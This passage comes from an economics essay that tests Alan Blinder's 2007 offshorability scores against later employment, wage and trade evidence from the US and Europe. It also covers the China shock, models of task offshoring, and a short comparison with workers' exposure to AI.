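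Telemarketers and customer service representatives are another useful comparison, because both spend much of their time on the telephone. Blinder gave telemarketers an offshorability score of 95. He split customer service representatives into four groups, scored three of them 94, 70 and 38, and thought the fourth could not be moved abroad. Telemarketing employment then fell steeply, while customer service employed more Americans in 2019 than in 2005. A rating of how easily work can be moved abroad cannot explain both outcomes. Telemarketers faced a problem unrelated to foreign labour, because households could put their numbers on a national do-not-call list from 2003. Some customer service work did move abroad, but companies also wanted more of it.

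Changes to occupational codes also make the scores hard to test. Since Blinder wrote, the number of computer programmers, who scored 100, has fallen a long way, while the number of software engineers, who scored 74, has risen. But the government revised its codes in 2010 and 2018, renaming software engineers "software developers" in the process, and some people who would once have been called programmers are now called software developers. If an employer changes only the name of a job in this way, a test that treats the two occupations as separate will count the change as evidence for the score of 100 and against the score of 74.

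### Working from home

The scores did predict which occupations would have more people working from home. Using the American Community Survey, which asks whether employed people work at home, Ozimek found that in 2017 the share who did was significantly higher in the occupations Blinder had scored as more offshorable. That share had also risen most in those occupations over the previous decade. The relationship between the scores and this rise was highly significant in a variety of models, unlike the relationship between the scores and job growth.

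Only 3.3% of workers nationally worked from home in 2000, and 5.2% did in 2017. The survey behind these figures misses people who work remotely for part of the week or from somewhere other than home. In a 2019 survey commissioned by Upwork and the Freelancers Union, 9.5% of workers did all their work remotely and another 26.6% did some of their work remotely.

Blinder had judged which work could be done outside the office without losing much quality, and employers later allowed home working in roughly the occupations he had identified. This is good evidence that his scores captured feasibility, the first of the four steps between a score and a lost job. But it supports only part of his ranking. Packaging machine operators can't work from home, and they scored 68 because the whole factory could move to another country. Home working therefore can't be used to check his scores for the millions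 of factory jobs in the middle of his scale.

Not all remote work can be done by someone abroad. Broecke cites a study by Brinatti and colleagues of a large online job platform where freelancers did all the work remotely. Even there, clients sent less than a third of grant-writing jobs and 24% of corporate law jobs to another country.

Ozimek concluded that US firms had mostly responded to better communications by hiring remote workers in the US instead of offshoring. In his data, home working grew and employment held up in the occupations with high offshorability scores. But he had no count of the jobs in each occupation that went abroad, so he could not tell whether firms chose remote work instead of offshoring or did both. A firm could, for example, have sent its routine programming to India and let its remaining programmers work from home.

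### How far to trust the result

The most serious gap in Ozimek's test is that it includes no estimate of how these occupations would have grown without offshoring. Many of the highest scores went to computing and data jobs, and American companies' demand for computing rose sharply that decade. Suppose one of these occupations would have grown by 40% if all the work had stayed in the country, but grew by 20% because half of the new jobs went abroad. Ozimek's data would show only the 20% growth, which would look like a success for American workers.

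Blinder's paper allows a partial check on whether strong underlying demand was hiding large losses. Blinder compared his index with the Bureau's projections of job growth from 2004 to 2014 and found a rank correlation of almost exactly zero. He took this as a reason for caution about the projections, and suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau expected. The projections are a rough guide to how a well-informed forecaster expected each occupation to grow. If neither projected nor actual growth was related to the score, then the offshorable occupations did not, on the whole, fall short of expectations. That counts against the idea that strong demand was hiding large losses, though the check is loose, because the projected and actual growth figures cover periods about three years apart and the Bureau had already tried to allow for offshoring in its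 projections.

The recession could have distorted the result in either direction. Most construction jobs were at the bottom of Blinder's scale because the work has to be done on site. Construction lost a great many jobs after 2007, which would make offshorable work look better by comparison. Factory jobs, which he placed in the middle, also declined sharply. The variants Ozimek lists change the weights and how occupations are matched, but they do not adjust for industry or education.

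The results also depend on how low scores are treated. Blinder classed most occupations as impossible to move offshore, and Ozimek gave all the matched ones the same score of 25. Because so many occupations share one score, the fitted line depends heavily on how that group compares with the occupations scored above it. Excluding the group solves that problem but leaves a much smaller sample, made up only of jobs that Blinder thought could at least conceivably move.

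Errors in the scores would also flatten the regression line. The human resources professional's ranking of movable jobs correlated at only 0.38 with Blinder's. If both rankings were equally prone to error and their errors were independent, only about 38% of the variation in either set of scores would reflect real differences in offshorability. A regression on such scores would shrink the slope to about 38% of its true size, so a real difference of 10 percentage points in growth would appear as about 4. The shrinkage is probably smaller across the full list, where the easy cases make the scores more reliable. Averaging the scores of merged occupations adds some further error.

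For these reasons, the lack of a significant relationship does not show that offshoring had no effect. If 414 occupations are split into two equal groups, and growth within each group has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference must then be about 6 points to be significant. If offshoring cut growth by 5 points in one group, the test would fail to detect it more often than not. Blinder's broadest total is 37.8 million offshorable jobs. A loss of 5 per cent of them, or 1.9 million jobs, could go undetected, but a loss of even a quarter of the 37.8 million would be hard to miss.

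Ozimek wrote the report while he was chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Upwork had a commercial interest in the conclusion that remote work is good for Americans. This matters little for the comparison of scores with job growth, because anyone can repeat it with Blinder's printed scores and the Census Bureau's published employment data.

Ozimek also used Upwork's records to argue that Americans can compete with foreign labour. US clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, and clients elsewhere had hired about as many Americans as Indians over five years. But the records cover only firms that chose to use the platform, so they would not include a bank that opens its own office in Mumbai or hires a large Indian contractor.

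### Evidence from Europe

*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) tested offshorability scores on 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. It used the ratings that professional coders made for Blinder and Krueger, averaged within each of 21 broad occupations.

Goos and colleagues first checked whether the ratings matched the work that companies actually moved, which Ozimek could not do. They used 460 news summaries, from May 2002 to June 2008, of companies in Europe sending work abroad. They could identify the affected occupations in 415 cases, and counted the cases for each occupation. An occupation that the coders rated one standard deviation higher had, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations more cases. The ratings accounted for 39% of the variation between occupations.

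Machine operators and assemblers had both the highest rating and the most recorded cases. Precision and handicraft workers, who include printers, had the second-highest rating but hardly any recorded cases. Scientists and engineers also had a high rating but fewer cases than average. News reports are an imperfect record, partly because large occupations tend to appear in more of them, but the ratings did partly predict which jobs firms would move.

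Some simpler measures did worse. One, calculated from O*NET, treated a job as less offshorable if the worker had to be on site. It was not significantly related to the offshoring cases, and the estimated relationship was the opposite of what was expected. Goos and colleagues suggest that this is because a company can move the whole site, which Blinder's third question had allowed for.

Within an industry, with output and costs held constant, employment measured in hours worked grew 0.40 percentage points a year more slowly in an occupation one standard deviation more offshorable. Over 17 years, that adds up to a gap of nearly 7%. The estimate was about twice as large in a northern group of countries that included Britain and Ireland, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

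The effect disappeared once routine work was taken into account. Economists call tasks "routine" if they follow explicit rules, which makes them easier to program into a computer. Offshorable occupations also tended to be routine, with a correlation of 0.46 between the two measures. In a model that included both measures and adjusted for wages, hours grew about 1.1% a year more slowly for each standard deviation of routine work. The estimate for offshorability became slightly positive, at 0.18% a year with a standard error of 0.19. The plausible range, about −0.2% to +0.5%, excludes the 0.40% loss estimated when offshorability was the only measure.

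A comparison of offshorability with job growth can therefore also err in the opposite direction from Ozimek's, by attributing to offshoring jobs that were lost to computers. Data entry is an obvious candidate for this error, since it is both highly offshorable and highly routine. Separating the two causes is difficult with only 21 occupations, and the results have varied with the details of the analysis. In a 2011 version of the paper, Goos and colleagues measured offshorability directly from the 415 news cases. They again found that routine work had the larger effect, but concluded that offshoring did play a role.

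The European and American results also measure different things. Goos and colleagues held each industry's output constant, so their estimates leave out any jobs added when offshoring lowers prices and raises sales. Ozimek's employment figures include those jobs. An occupation could need fewer hours per unit of output, as in the European estimates, and still have as many workers as before.

### Was this a fair test of Blinder?

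Blinder's 2007 totals covered jobs that could move, not jobs that would, so a decade of employment data cannot refute them.

Blinder went further in his public statements. Ozimek quotes him warning that tens of millions more Americans would begin to feel "an element of job insecurity" that only manufacturing workers had known until then. In slides for a November 2007 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Blinder wrote that offshoring would eventually be "a very large phenomenon". He thought it might be the most important issue in political economy for the next generation.

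Others had started treating his numbers as a forecast even before the 2007 index appeared. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), the think tank ITIF said his thesis was that offshoring would probably send one in three American jobs overseas, but his figure was for jobs that might be able to move. The Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* contrasted his paper with his press interviews and argued that if offshoring really threatened tens of millions of jobs, "we should have seen some sign of it by now".

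Blinder's claim that 22% to 29% of jobs could move offshore was about feasibility, and the growth of home working gives it some support, at least for office jobs. He also made a cautious prediction about employment, suggesting that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau projected. Across the whole scale, Ozimek's results don't support that prediction, and the small net loss in the top tier supports it only slightly.

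The warning about insecurity is harder to judge, because people can feel less secure without losing their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute argued in *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* that the availability of foreign labour holds down wages even if employers never use it, because it gives them more workers to choose from. Employment counts would not show this effect. The limited evidence is mixed, as Blinder's 2007 paper found lower pay in the most offshorable occupations but his survey with Krueger did not.

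The timing of the data is also a partial defence of Blinder. He described what technology might allow within "a decade or two" of 2007, and firms might take longer to act on it. Ozimek's data end before the pandemic, which made remote work far more common. Broecke reports that Americans did 28% of paid workdays from home in June 2023, about four times the share in 2019, and that 7.3% of senior managers in the United States said they were moving more jobs abroad because of remote work. The Upjohn Institute lists a 2025 article by Munyikwa, Simon and colleagues titled "American Companies are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs". A large wave of offshoring could still come, but defending the original warning on that basis makes it very hard to disprove.

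Blinder's scores were a poor guide to which occupations would grow over the following ten years. Anyone who used them to choose a career or plan a retraining programme would have gone wrong about as often as right. It is unfair, though, to say that he wrongly predicted the loss of a quarter of American jobs.

### The forecast that nobody can check

Forrester predicted that 3.4 million US service jobs would actually move offshore by 2015. This forecast should be easier to check than Blinder's index, but checking it requires a count of the jobs that moved, and the Congressional Research Service could not find a comprehensive one.

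We can't tell from net employment how many jobs moved abroad, because the small net loss in the occupations rated most offshorable could be the result of two million jobs leaving and American employers creating 1.8 million others.

A loss of 3.4 million jobs over the 13 years from Forrester's first forecast in 2002 averages about 260,000 a year, or 0.2% of US employment. Even if the forecast had been correct, losses of that size would have been almost invisible in the national totals. By comparison, about 2.5 million workers a year were displaced from all causes between 2023 and 2025.

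Indirect evidence suggests that offshoring accounted for a small share of job losses. Mankiw and Swagel, in *The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing* (2006), concluded that it was unlikely to explain a meaningful share of the losses in the downturn of the early 2000s, although the data had important gaps. Broecke finds that studies of direct job losses tend to attribute far fewer to offshoring than to bankruptcies, closures and restructuring. Forrester's forecast of 260,000 jobs a year is compatible with both findings, because that would also be a small share of all job losses. The true number could have been half or twice Forrester's figure, and the available statistics would not show which.

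## What actual offshoring did to workers

Nobody counted the jobs that went abroad, but the US government records what American firms pay foreign suppliers and how many people American multinationals employ in other countries. Several economists have linked these records to surveys of workers. Their measures are based on work that firms had already moved, so they reflect both whether firms could move the work and whether they chose to.

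### Services bought from China and India

For office work, the most direct evidence comes from imports of services. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, asks US firms what services they buy from unaffiliated foreign companies. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2017), Liu and Trefler matched each white-collar occupation that Blinder had scored above 50 with one of ten types of imported service. They matched systems analysts, for example, with computer and information services. Imports of these services from China and India grew by more than 40% a year between 1995 and 2005.

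Liu and Trefler then followed workers using the Current Population Survey, a large household survey that covers the same addresses in March of two consecutive years. Of the 172,994 workers they could follow between 1996 and 2007, 38,719 were in the movable white-collar occupations. They tested whether these workers were more likely to change occupation, become unemployed or lose pay when imports of their kind of service were growing.

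Liu and Trefler's findings changed a good deal as they revised their paper. *Much Ado About Nothing* (2008) found that service trade with China and India was, on balance, slightly good for American workers. *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2011) reached a more worrying conclusion, and the estimates changed again in the version a journal published under the same title in 2019.

| Version | Changes of occupation | Unemployment | Earnings |
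|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | All changes 2% less frequent | 0.1% less time unemployed | 1.5% higher |
| 2011 | Downward moves 17% more frequent | Moves into unemployment up 0.9 points | 2.3% lower for those who kept their occupation |
| 2017 | Downward moves up from 21% to 24.4% | Rate up from 3.0% to 3.9% | 2.3% lower on average |
| 2019 | Downward moves up from 21% to 28% | Rate up from 3.0% to 3.5%, imprecisely measured | 1% lower on average |

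The 2008 figures combine the effects of imports and exports over nine years, while the later ones cover imports alone over ten. From 2011, the two economists also separated moves to lower-paying occupations from moves to higher-paying ones, instead of counting all changes together. The estimated effect also depended on the length of the period. In the 2017 version, import growth over the previous three years raised downward moves by 1.6 percentage points, and growth over seven years raised them by 3.7. The versions differ in too many ways to tell which change did most to reverse the result.

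The ten-year figures in the 2017 version assume that imports grew by 0.18 log points a year, as they did in business, professional and technical services. Over a decade that is 1.8 log points, or about a sixfold increase. Each log point raised the share of workers moving down by about 1.9 percentage points, so 1.8 log points would raise it by the 3.4 points shown in the table.

These estimates are less secure than the large sample suggests. All 38,719 workers share ten series of import figures, so an unrelated boom or slump in one or two types of service could affect the result. The data also leave out the work that US firms send to their own offices abroad. Most importantly, Liu and Trefler found no sign that job switching had risen in the movable occupations relative to the others. Blinder's index alone therefore predicted job switching no better than it had predicted job growth. The effect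 appeared only when they compared services whose imports grew at different rates.

### Large losses behind a small average

A fall of 1% or 2% in average earnings over ten years is hard to notice, but some workers lost much more. In the 2017 version, workers who moved to a lower-paying occupation earned about 15% less than similar workers who stayed, and those who became unemployed earned 43% less. These earnings gaps apply to all such moves, whatever the cause, and imports made the moves more common.

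Losses this large can look small in an average. Suppose that, among 1,000 white-collar workers, imports cause 34 more to move down and 9 more to become unemployed. If the first group lose 15% of their pay and the second lose 43%, the total loss equals about 0.9% of the pay of all 1,000. A 0.9% pay cut for everyone would produce the same average, but no household would be hurt nearly as badly.

Some workers also gained. In the 2019 version, upward moves rose from 17% to 23%, almost as large an increase as for downward moves. In the 2017 version, workers who moved up earned about 13% more than similar workers who stayed.

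It is harder to say how much of the 15% loss the move itself caused. The workers who moved down went to occupations that paid about 22% less, after adjusting for education and other characteristics, but their own pay fell by only about 13%. They also had less schooling than the workers who stayed, and may have differed in ways the survey does not record. Economists call it *sorting* when people end up in occupations that suit their abilities. In 2011, Liu and Trefler found a loss from moving down only if they assumed no sorting on unrecorded traits. When they allowed for such sorting, switching caused by trade had no significant effect on earnings. By 2017 they had changed their method and found similar losses whether or not they allowed for it.

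### Lower pay by occupation, not by industry

Other economists measured offshoring by the number of people US multinationals employed abroad. *Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers* (Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) combined these figures with data on trade in goods and on the pay of about 3 million US workers between 1984 and 2002. It measured workers' exposure both by industry and by occupation.

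An occupation's exposure was the average exposure of the industries in which its members had worked in 1983. If half of them worked in an industry where imports later took 40% of the market, and the other half in one with no imports, everyone in the occupation had an exposure of 20%. So a bookkeeper in a hospital had the same exposure as a bookkeeper in a shoe factory, which makes sense if the two compete for the same jobs.

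Offshoring to low-income countries had no significant effect on US pay when measured by industry. But when measured by occupation, a 10% increase in employment at affiliates in those countries was associated with a 0.4% fall in pay overall and a 0.7% fall in the most routine occupations. These falls were larger at the end of the period, between 1997 and 2002, at about 1% overall and 2% in the most routine occupations. Higher employment at affiliates in rich countries was associated with higher US pay.

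US multinationals nearly doubled their employment in low-income countries over the whole period. The estimate for all years implies that a doubling would lower pay in the most routine occupations by about 5%, compared with occupations whose exposure did not change. The industry and occupational results are not perfectly comparable, because the industry results cover only manufacturing and the occupational results cover the whole economy. Ebenstein and colleagues gave a plausible explanation for the difference, which is that workers who kept their factory jobs also kept their pay, while those who left manufacturing took lower-paying work elsewhere. A study of manufacturing alone would miss the workers who left.

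They estimated that a change of occupation caused by trade cut pay by 12% to 17%. This widely cited figure depends heavily on the method. In a simple comparison, workers who changed occupation did no worse than those who stayed. To isolate the changes that trade had caused, the researchers used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who switches but should not otherwise affect pay. They used whether a worker's occupation had above-average exposure to offshoring. Workers in exposed occupations were 9.4 percentage points more likely to switch than other workers, and the 12% estimate implies that their pay grew about 1.1% less. The method attributes all of that shortfall to the extra switchers, since 1.1 divided by 0.094 is about 12. The study's other results suggest that some of the shortfall was lower pay for people who stayed in exposed occupations. If so, switching reduced pay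 by less than 12%.

Computers may also explain some of the losses, as in the European data, because the losses were concentrated in routine jobs. Ebenstein and colleagues adjusted for computer use. They also found that an occupation's exposure in 2002 was unrelated to its pay in the 1980s, before most of the offshoring, so the result does not simply reflect a decline that had begun long before. Software that arrived in the late 1990s, at the same time as the offshoring, could still have contributed, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully separate the two.

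### Opposite effects within office work

Offshoring can change which jobs exist as well as what they pay. Crinò (2007), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, studied 58 white-collar occupations in 144 US industries between 1997 and 2002. He measured service offshoring as the share of imported services in an industry's non-energy input purchases. The average share rose from 2.5% to 5.4% over those five years.

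Crinò found that offshoring raised employment in occupations whose typical worker had at least a bachelor's degree, and lowered it in the rest. He then classed occupations as tradable using criteria much like Blinder's, namely that the work was routine, needed no face-to-face contact and was easy to deliver remotely. Offshoring reduced employment in tradable occupations at every skill level, while complex occupations that were hard to move tended to gain jobs. He suggested that earlier studies had found small effects on total employment because gains in some occupations offset losses in others.

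Crinò's later versions support the pattern but differ on what it means for the number of jobs. In the 2009 version of *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, he still described an increase in highly skilled employment and a decrease in the rest. In the published version (2010), he extended the data to 2006 and claimed only that skilled occupations gained relative to less skilled ones, and that tradable occupations lost relative to others of similar skill. Both claims could be true even if employment grew in every group.

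Crinò's tradable label, like Blinder's score, was a judgment about which jobs could be offshored. Unlike Blinder, Crinò combined it with a measure of how much offshoring each industry was doing, and the label helped predict which jobs suffered. Feasibility scores are more useful once firms have started moving jobs.

### Displacement and new jobs in the same factories

Wright estimated job losses and gains separately for 464 US manufacturing industries between 2001 and 2007. He measured offshoring as the imported share of the intermediate goods, such as parts, that each industry bought. A firm with booming sales might both hire more workers and buy more parts from China, which would make offshoring look good for jobs. To avoid this problem, he relied on the growth in Chinese supply after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and on where China was already strong in 1997.

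When the imported share rose by one percentage point, production workers' hours fell by 0.29% for a given level of output. But output rose by about 1%, and the extra work made up for 69% of the loss. Over the whole period, Wright attributed a net loss of 69,000 production jobs to offshoring, out of 1.2 million that disappeared. His percentages imply that offshoring displaced about 230,000 workers and created about 160,000 jobs, though not necessarily for the same people.

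These numbers are fragile. When Wright estimated the equations for displacement and output separately, the displacement effect was no longer negative. He also reports that offshoring raised total manufacturing employment by 2.6%, which his other results don't seem to support. A loss of 69,000 out of 11 million production jobs is about 0.6%, and he estimates a gain of just under 1% among other manufacturing workers, who made up 29% of the total. Together, these changes imply a slight fall in total manufacturing employment.

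Wright also tested an offshorability score directly. He rated occupations by how routine they were and how little they involved other people, averaged the ratings for each industry, and compared the averages with the offshoring that followed. Industries with higher scores later offshored more. Wright called the score a strong predictor, but it accounted for only 3% of the variation in offshoring between industries, so the score alone was little help in predicting which industries would move work abroad.

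### Chinese goods imports

The losses from imports of Chinese goods were much easier to see. Economists call the surge in these imports during the 1990s and 2000s the *China shock*. *AI versus the China Shock* (2026), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, summarises research showing that in many factory towns, workers who lost jobs did not move to growing places and industries, which economists had expected them to do. The jobs were not replaced, and many of the people who stayed stopped looking for work.

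The think tank measured exposure by how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output, adapting a measure by the economist David Autor and colleagues. It assigned workers the figure for their industry. About 82% of workers had no exposure, and another 14% worked in industries where imports rose by less than 15 percentage points. The remaining 5%, about 6 million people, worked in industries with larger increases, such as computers (54 points), toys and sporting goods (70) and footwear (77).

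Low-paid manufacturing workers in the most exposed industries lost earnings equal to 1.2 years of their starting pay over the next 16 years, compared with similar workers in less exposed industries. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing. Here too, averages can hide losses. Liu and Trefler cite a study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that found Chinese imports had no effect on the average earnings of manufacturing workers, while those of other workers fell by only 0.8%.

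Economists still disagree about how many jobs were lost, with estimates ranging from 1 to 2 million. Even 2 million is only a third of the 6 million workers in the most exposed group, and some of the losses were at suppliers and other businesses outside that group. High exposure did not mean a job would disappear, even when imports were already taking over the market.

### Why import growth was a better guide than offshorability

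The China measure worked largely because it recorded purchases that had already happened. A rise of 77 points in footwear means many customers had already switched to Chinese shoes. Blinder gave a standard manufacturing job the same score whatever the factory made, so his index could not distinguish footwear from industries where Chinese imports barely grew. Only about a third of manufacturing workers were in the most exposed group.

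Nobody could have calculated the measure in advance, because imports and job losses grew over the same years. The import figures help to explain the losses, but to warn a shoe worker in 1991, an economist would have had to predict the imports first.

Concentration also made the damage easier to detect and harder to recover from. Most workers were unexposed, so researchers had a clear comparison group. In the ten most exposed local labour markets, exposure was 5.8 times the average. Layoffs and closures end about 30 million US jobs in a normal year, so 2 million losses spread evenly across the country over 16 years would have been hard to detect. Movable office jobs, by contrast, exist in every kind of business. Even in manufacturing, Liu and Trefler classed 24% of workers as holding movable white-collar jobs, including programming and accounting.

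Chinese goods also replaced whole products. When a shop switches to imported shoes, the American factory loses the sale, and its cutters, machine operators and bookkeepers lose work. A factory that imports only the soles still has shoes to sell, possibly at a lower price, so this kind of importing could create Wright's offsetting jobs.

The Economic Innovation Group compared the workers most exposed to Chinese imports with those most exposed to AI. It measured AI exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed in 2023. Nobody knows what share puts a job at risk, so the group tried several cut-offs, ranging from at least half of tasks, which covers 27% of workers, to at least 90%, which covers less than 1%.

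| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure records | Imports that arrived | Tasks AI could speed up |
| Share of workers | 5% | 27% |
| Workers with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Workers in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas, relative to average | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

The think tank concludes that an AI shock would probably do less lasting damage, because the exposed workers are better educated, better paid and more evenly spread across the country. The first row of the table is a reason for caution, because every accountant has the same AI score wherever they work. A place's exposure therefore depends only on its mix of occupations. If firms in a few cities adopt AI much faster than firms elsewhere, actual losses could be far more concentrated than the scores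 suggest.

Education may protect workers less than the comparison implies. Almost half of the workers in Liu and Trefler's movable occupations had a college degree, and those who moved down or became unemployed still lost a lot of pay, at least in the first year. The best-paid workers in the China shock fared well partly because they could leave the exposed industries. An accountant at a shoe company could take a similar job at a hospital, but that would not help if AI reduced the demand for accountants everywhere. Consistent with this, Ebenstein and colleagues found that pay fell with the exposure of a worker's occupation, not with that of the industry.

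## Why much offshorable work stayed in the United States

In 2019, Blinder told the New York Times, in remarks reprinted by the magazine Governing, that he had "missed the boat" in thinking that the huge gap in labour costs would push office work "to India rather than to South Dakota". He added that people worried about offshoring had not thought much about the other costs of moving work.

His explanation concerns work that never left the country, but a second mechanism applies to work that did. If offshoring makes a product cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the firm may then need more people for the tasks it still does at home. The offshorability scores measured neither mechanism.

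### When a task is worth moving

*Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006; journal version 2008) models how a firm decides whether to offshore each task. It assumes that a task takes at least as much labour from a distance as at home, and that some tasks take far more. If an hour's work in Chicago takes 1.2 hours of foreign labour, because of the extra time spent on instructions, checking and corrections, the task has a coordination multiple of 1.2.

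The firm moves a task if the foreign wage times this multiple is less than the home wage. If foreign workers earn 40% of the home wage, the firm moves every task with a multiple below 2.5 and keeps the rest. In the paper's notation, the break-even task *I* satisfies

*w* = *β* *t*(*I*) *w*\*,

where *w* is the home wage and *w*\* the foreign wage. The multiple has two parts: *t* depends on the task, and *β* reflects the general state of communications and transport. Better data links lower *β*, so more tasks become worth moving.

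A task with a multiple of 3 could still be offshorable by Blinder's definition, because someone abroad could do it well with enough time and supervision. But at these wages, no firm would save money by moving it.

### What makes distance expensive

Time zones are one reason for a high multiple. Mid-afternoon in New York is after midnight in Bangalore, so a question that a colleague in the same office could answer in a minute may wait until the next day, unless the firm pays people to work at night. The delay matters a great deal for work that involves constant questions, but hardly at all for forms that a clerk can key overnight.

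Distance reduces trade in services much as it reduces trade in goods. In *How Remote is the Offshoring Threat?*, Head, Mayer and Ries (2008) estimated this effect for several types of service across a large sample of countries, and found that the costs of distance were high but falling.

Broecke lists poor communication across languages and cultures, weak protection of intellectual property and a shortage of qualified staff among the main barriers to offshoring. Hiring remote employees abroad also raises legal questions, such as which country's courts would hear a dispute over their contracts. Firms worry about data protection and cybersecurity when people in another country handle their records.

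Supervision is harder when a manager can't easily say what good work looks like. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite Leamer and Storper's distinction between codifiable and tacit information. A manager can write down codifiable instructions, such as how to key a form, and check from a distance whether someone has followed them. Tacit information depends on shared experience, so the people involved need to know each other and stay in frequent contact. Looking for anything odd in a company's accounts relies more on tacit information.

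This may partly resolve the disagreement over routine work. Blinder thought that whether a job was routine mattered less than whether it needed personal contact, and he was probably right about which jobs people could do from abroad. But even when people abroad could do a job that calls for judgment, supervising them can be expensive.

Work is also hard to move abroad when its requirements keep changing. Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan, in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, compared offshoring to economist Raymond Vernon's "product cycle", in which a firm develops and debugs a new product at home and moves production abroad once the product is standardised. They expected research laboratories to stay mostly near home for the same reason. Broecke's review of companies that brought work back found complaints about quality and inflexibility, as well as costs that the companies had overlooked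 when they moved. Much of that evidence comes from manufacturers, so it is a weaker guide to office work.

Some work also depends on knowing the customer. Bhagwati and colleagues gave the example of older people with broken computers, who often could not follow repair instructions over the telephone and would pay a local technician to come to the house. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics allowed for local knowledge when they scored occupations, and Blinder allowed for personal contact. Neither estimated the dollar value of these things, so their scores could not show whether the savings from lower wages abroad would outweigh losing them.

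None of these obstacles is permanent. According to Broecke, Presidente and Frey found that research teams spread across different places used to make fewer scientific breakthroughs. The disadvantage reversed after 2010, probably because tools for working together had improved.

### Rising wages abroad and cheaper places at home

In 2007, Blinder mentioned reports that Infosys, Tata and Wipro were short of skilled workers and that pay in India was rising as a result. He gave this little weight because India had an enormous number of people whom firms could train over the next two decades. Broecke reports that the cost gap between rich countries and many offshore locations has since narrowed, and that labour costs in China have passed those in Mexico. A narrower gap keeps more work at home even if communications do not change. For example, if the foreign wage rises from 40% to 50% of the home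 wage, the break-even multiple falls from 2.5 to 2.

A cheaper location inside the United States has the same effect. A New York firm deciding whether to send work to India should compare India with the cheapest good alternative, which may be elsewhere in the United States. If workers in South Dakota will do the job for 75% of New York pay, a task is worth sending to India only if its multiple is below 1.875. South Dakota also has the same language as New York, much the same law and nearly the same working hours.

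The technology that made it easier to send work to India also made it easier to send it to cheaper parts of the United States. Ozimek argued that remote work could spread jobs around the country, and working from home grew most in the occupations Blinder had rated as offshorable.

Some evidence suggests that employers prefer to hire close to home. In a survey of US human resources executives that Broecke cites, only 5% of businesses had been willing before the pandemic to hire fully remote workers from anywhere in the world, rising to 10% by September 2020. The savings from offshoring may also be modest. Another study in the review estimated that moving abroad a quarter of all jobs suited to remote work would cut labour costs by 7% for French firms and 9% for British ones.

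This evidence doesn't measure how much work went to South Dakota instead of India. Blinder's explanation is plausible, but it is one economist's view in hindsight. *Job prospects*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the possibility that some work also stayed because American workers accepted lower pay. The review covers a 2009 book in which Blinder debated offshoring with other economists.

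### What critics said at the time

Bhagwati and colleagues doubted the warnings in 2004, writing that offshoring was "not always practical" and that, even where it was possible, a nearby supplier might do better. They cited an estimate that about 70% of US jobs were in services that require the worker and the customer to be in the same place. Blinder later put almost the same share, 71%, in his bottom category. The two sides therefore broadly agreed on how much work could not move, and disagreed mainly about the other 30%.

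Bhagwati and colleagues also estimated the number of offshored jobs from employment in the countries that received the work. India's software and services association reported that the number of people serving foreign clients rose by 353,000 between March 2000 and March 2004. About 70% of the increase, or roughly 62,000 workers a year, served clients in the United States. After adding Ireland, the Philippines and an allowance for other countries, they concluded that the total averaged at most 90,000 a year.

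That is about a third of the 260,000 a year that Forrester's forecast implied, although the forecast ran to 2015 and Forrester may have expected the pace to increase. The count is also only a rough guide to American job losses, because some of the new workers abroad did work that nobody in the United States would have been paid to do, and replacing one American may take more or fewer than one foreign worker.

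ITIF argued in 2006 that Blinder had exaggerated the number of jobs likely to move "probably by a factor of 10". It thought he had overestimated both how many jobs could move and what share of them would, and had left out the jobs that service exports would create. A tenth of his 2006 range is 4.2 to 5.6 million jobs, not far above Forrester's forecast.

Alan Reynolds, writing for the Cato Institute, examined employment in the 22 largest service and other occupations on Blinder's list. Between May 2002 and May 2005, 18 of them grew, and together they gained 7.7%. He also doubted that sales managers could do their jobs from another country, since customers expect "lunch or a handshake". His test was weak because it covered only three years at the end of a slump, while Blinder expected offshoring to take decades. It also gave no growth rate for other occupations.

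A central dispute in the 2009 book was how fast change would come. Blinder expected offshoring to spread faster than workers could adjust. Robert Lawrence of Harvard called him "Chicken Little" and predicted that "change will come slowly", and Douglas Irwin of Dartmouth agreed. Lawrence claimed that the evidence for this was overwhelming, but the reviewer thought he was exaggerating, since trade in services was still new and badly measured. Employment over the next decade went much as the critics expected, but they had little more data than Blinder when they made their case.

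### How offshoring can create work at home

Bhagwati and colleagues also described jobs that existed in the United States because other work had moved abroad. Information Management Consultants, a firm in Virginia, wanted to write software to help biotechnology companies use new research on the human genome. The project looked too expensive if only American programmers worked on it, but it became viable when the firm's Indian subsidiary did most of the coding. The firm went on to employ six engineers in the United States for each one in India. Although one example doesn't establish how common such cases were, it shows that the number of jobs in India could be a poor measure of jobs lost in the United States.

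Reynolds's figures fit the same pattern. In the three years he studied, the number of computer programmers fell by 68,000, or nearly 15%, while four other computing occupations on Blinder's list gained about 211,000 jobs. Cheap coding abroad may have increased the demand for people to design and manage software at home. But a general boom in computing would have produced similar numbers.

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg showed how such gains could reach even the workers whose tasks were moving abroad. In their main model, firms can offshore only low-skilled tasks, and better communications affect low-skilled workers' pay at home in three ways.

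- Firms save money on low-skilled work, just as if those workers had become more productive. Industries that use a lot of low-skilled labour save the most, so they expand and bid up wages.
- In a large country, this expansion can lower the world price of what those industries make, which pulls low-skilled wages back down.
- People whose tasks have moved abroad need other work, and their search for it can also push wages down.

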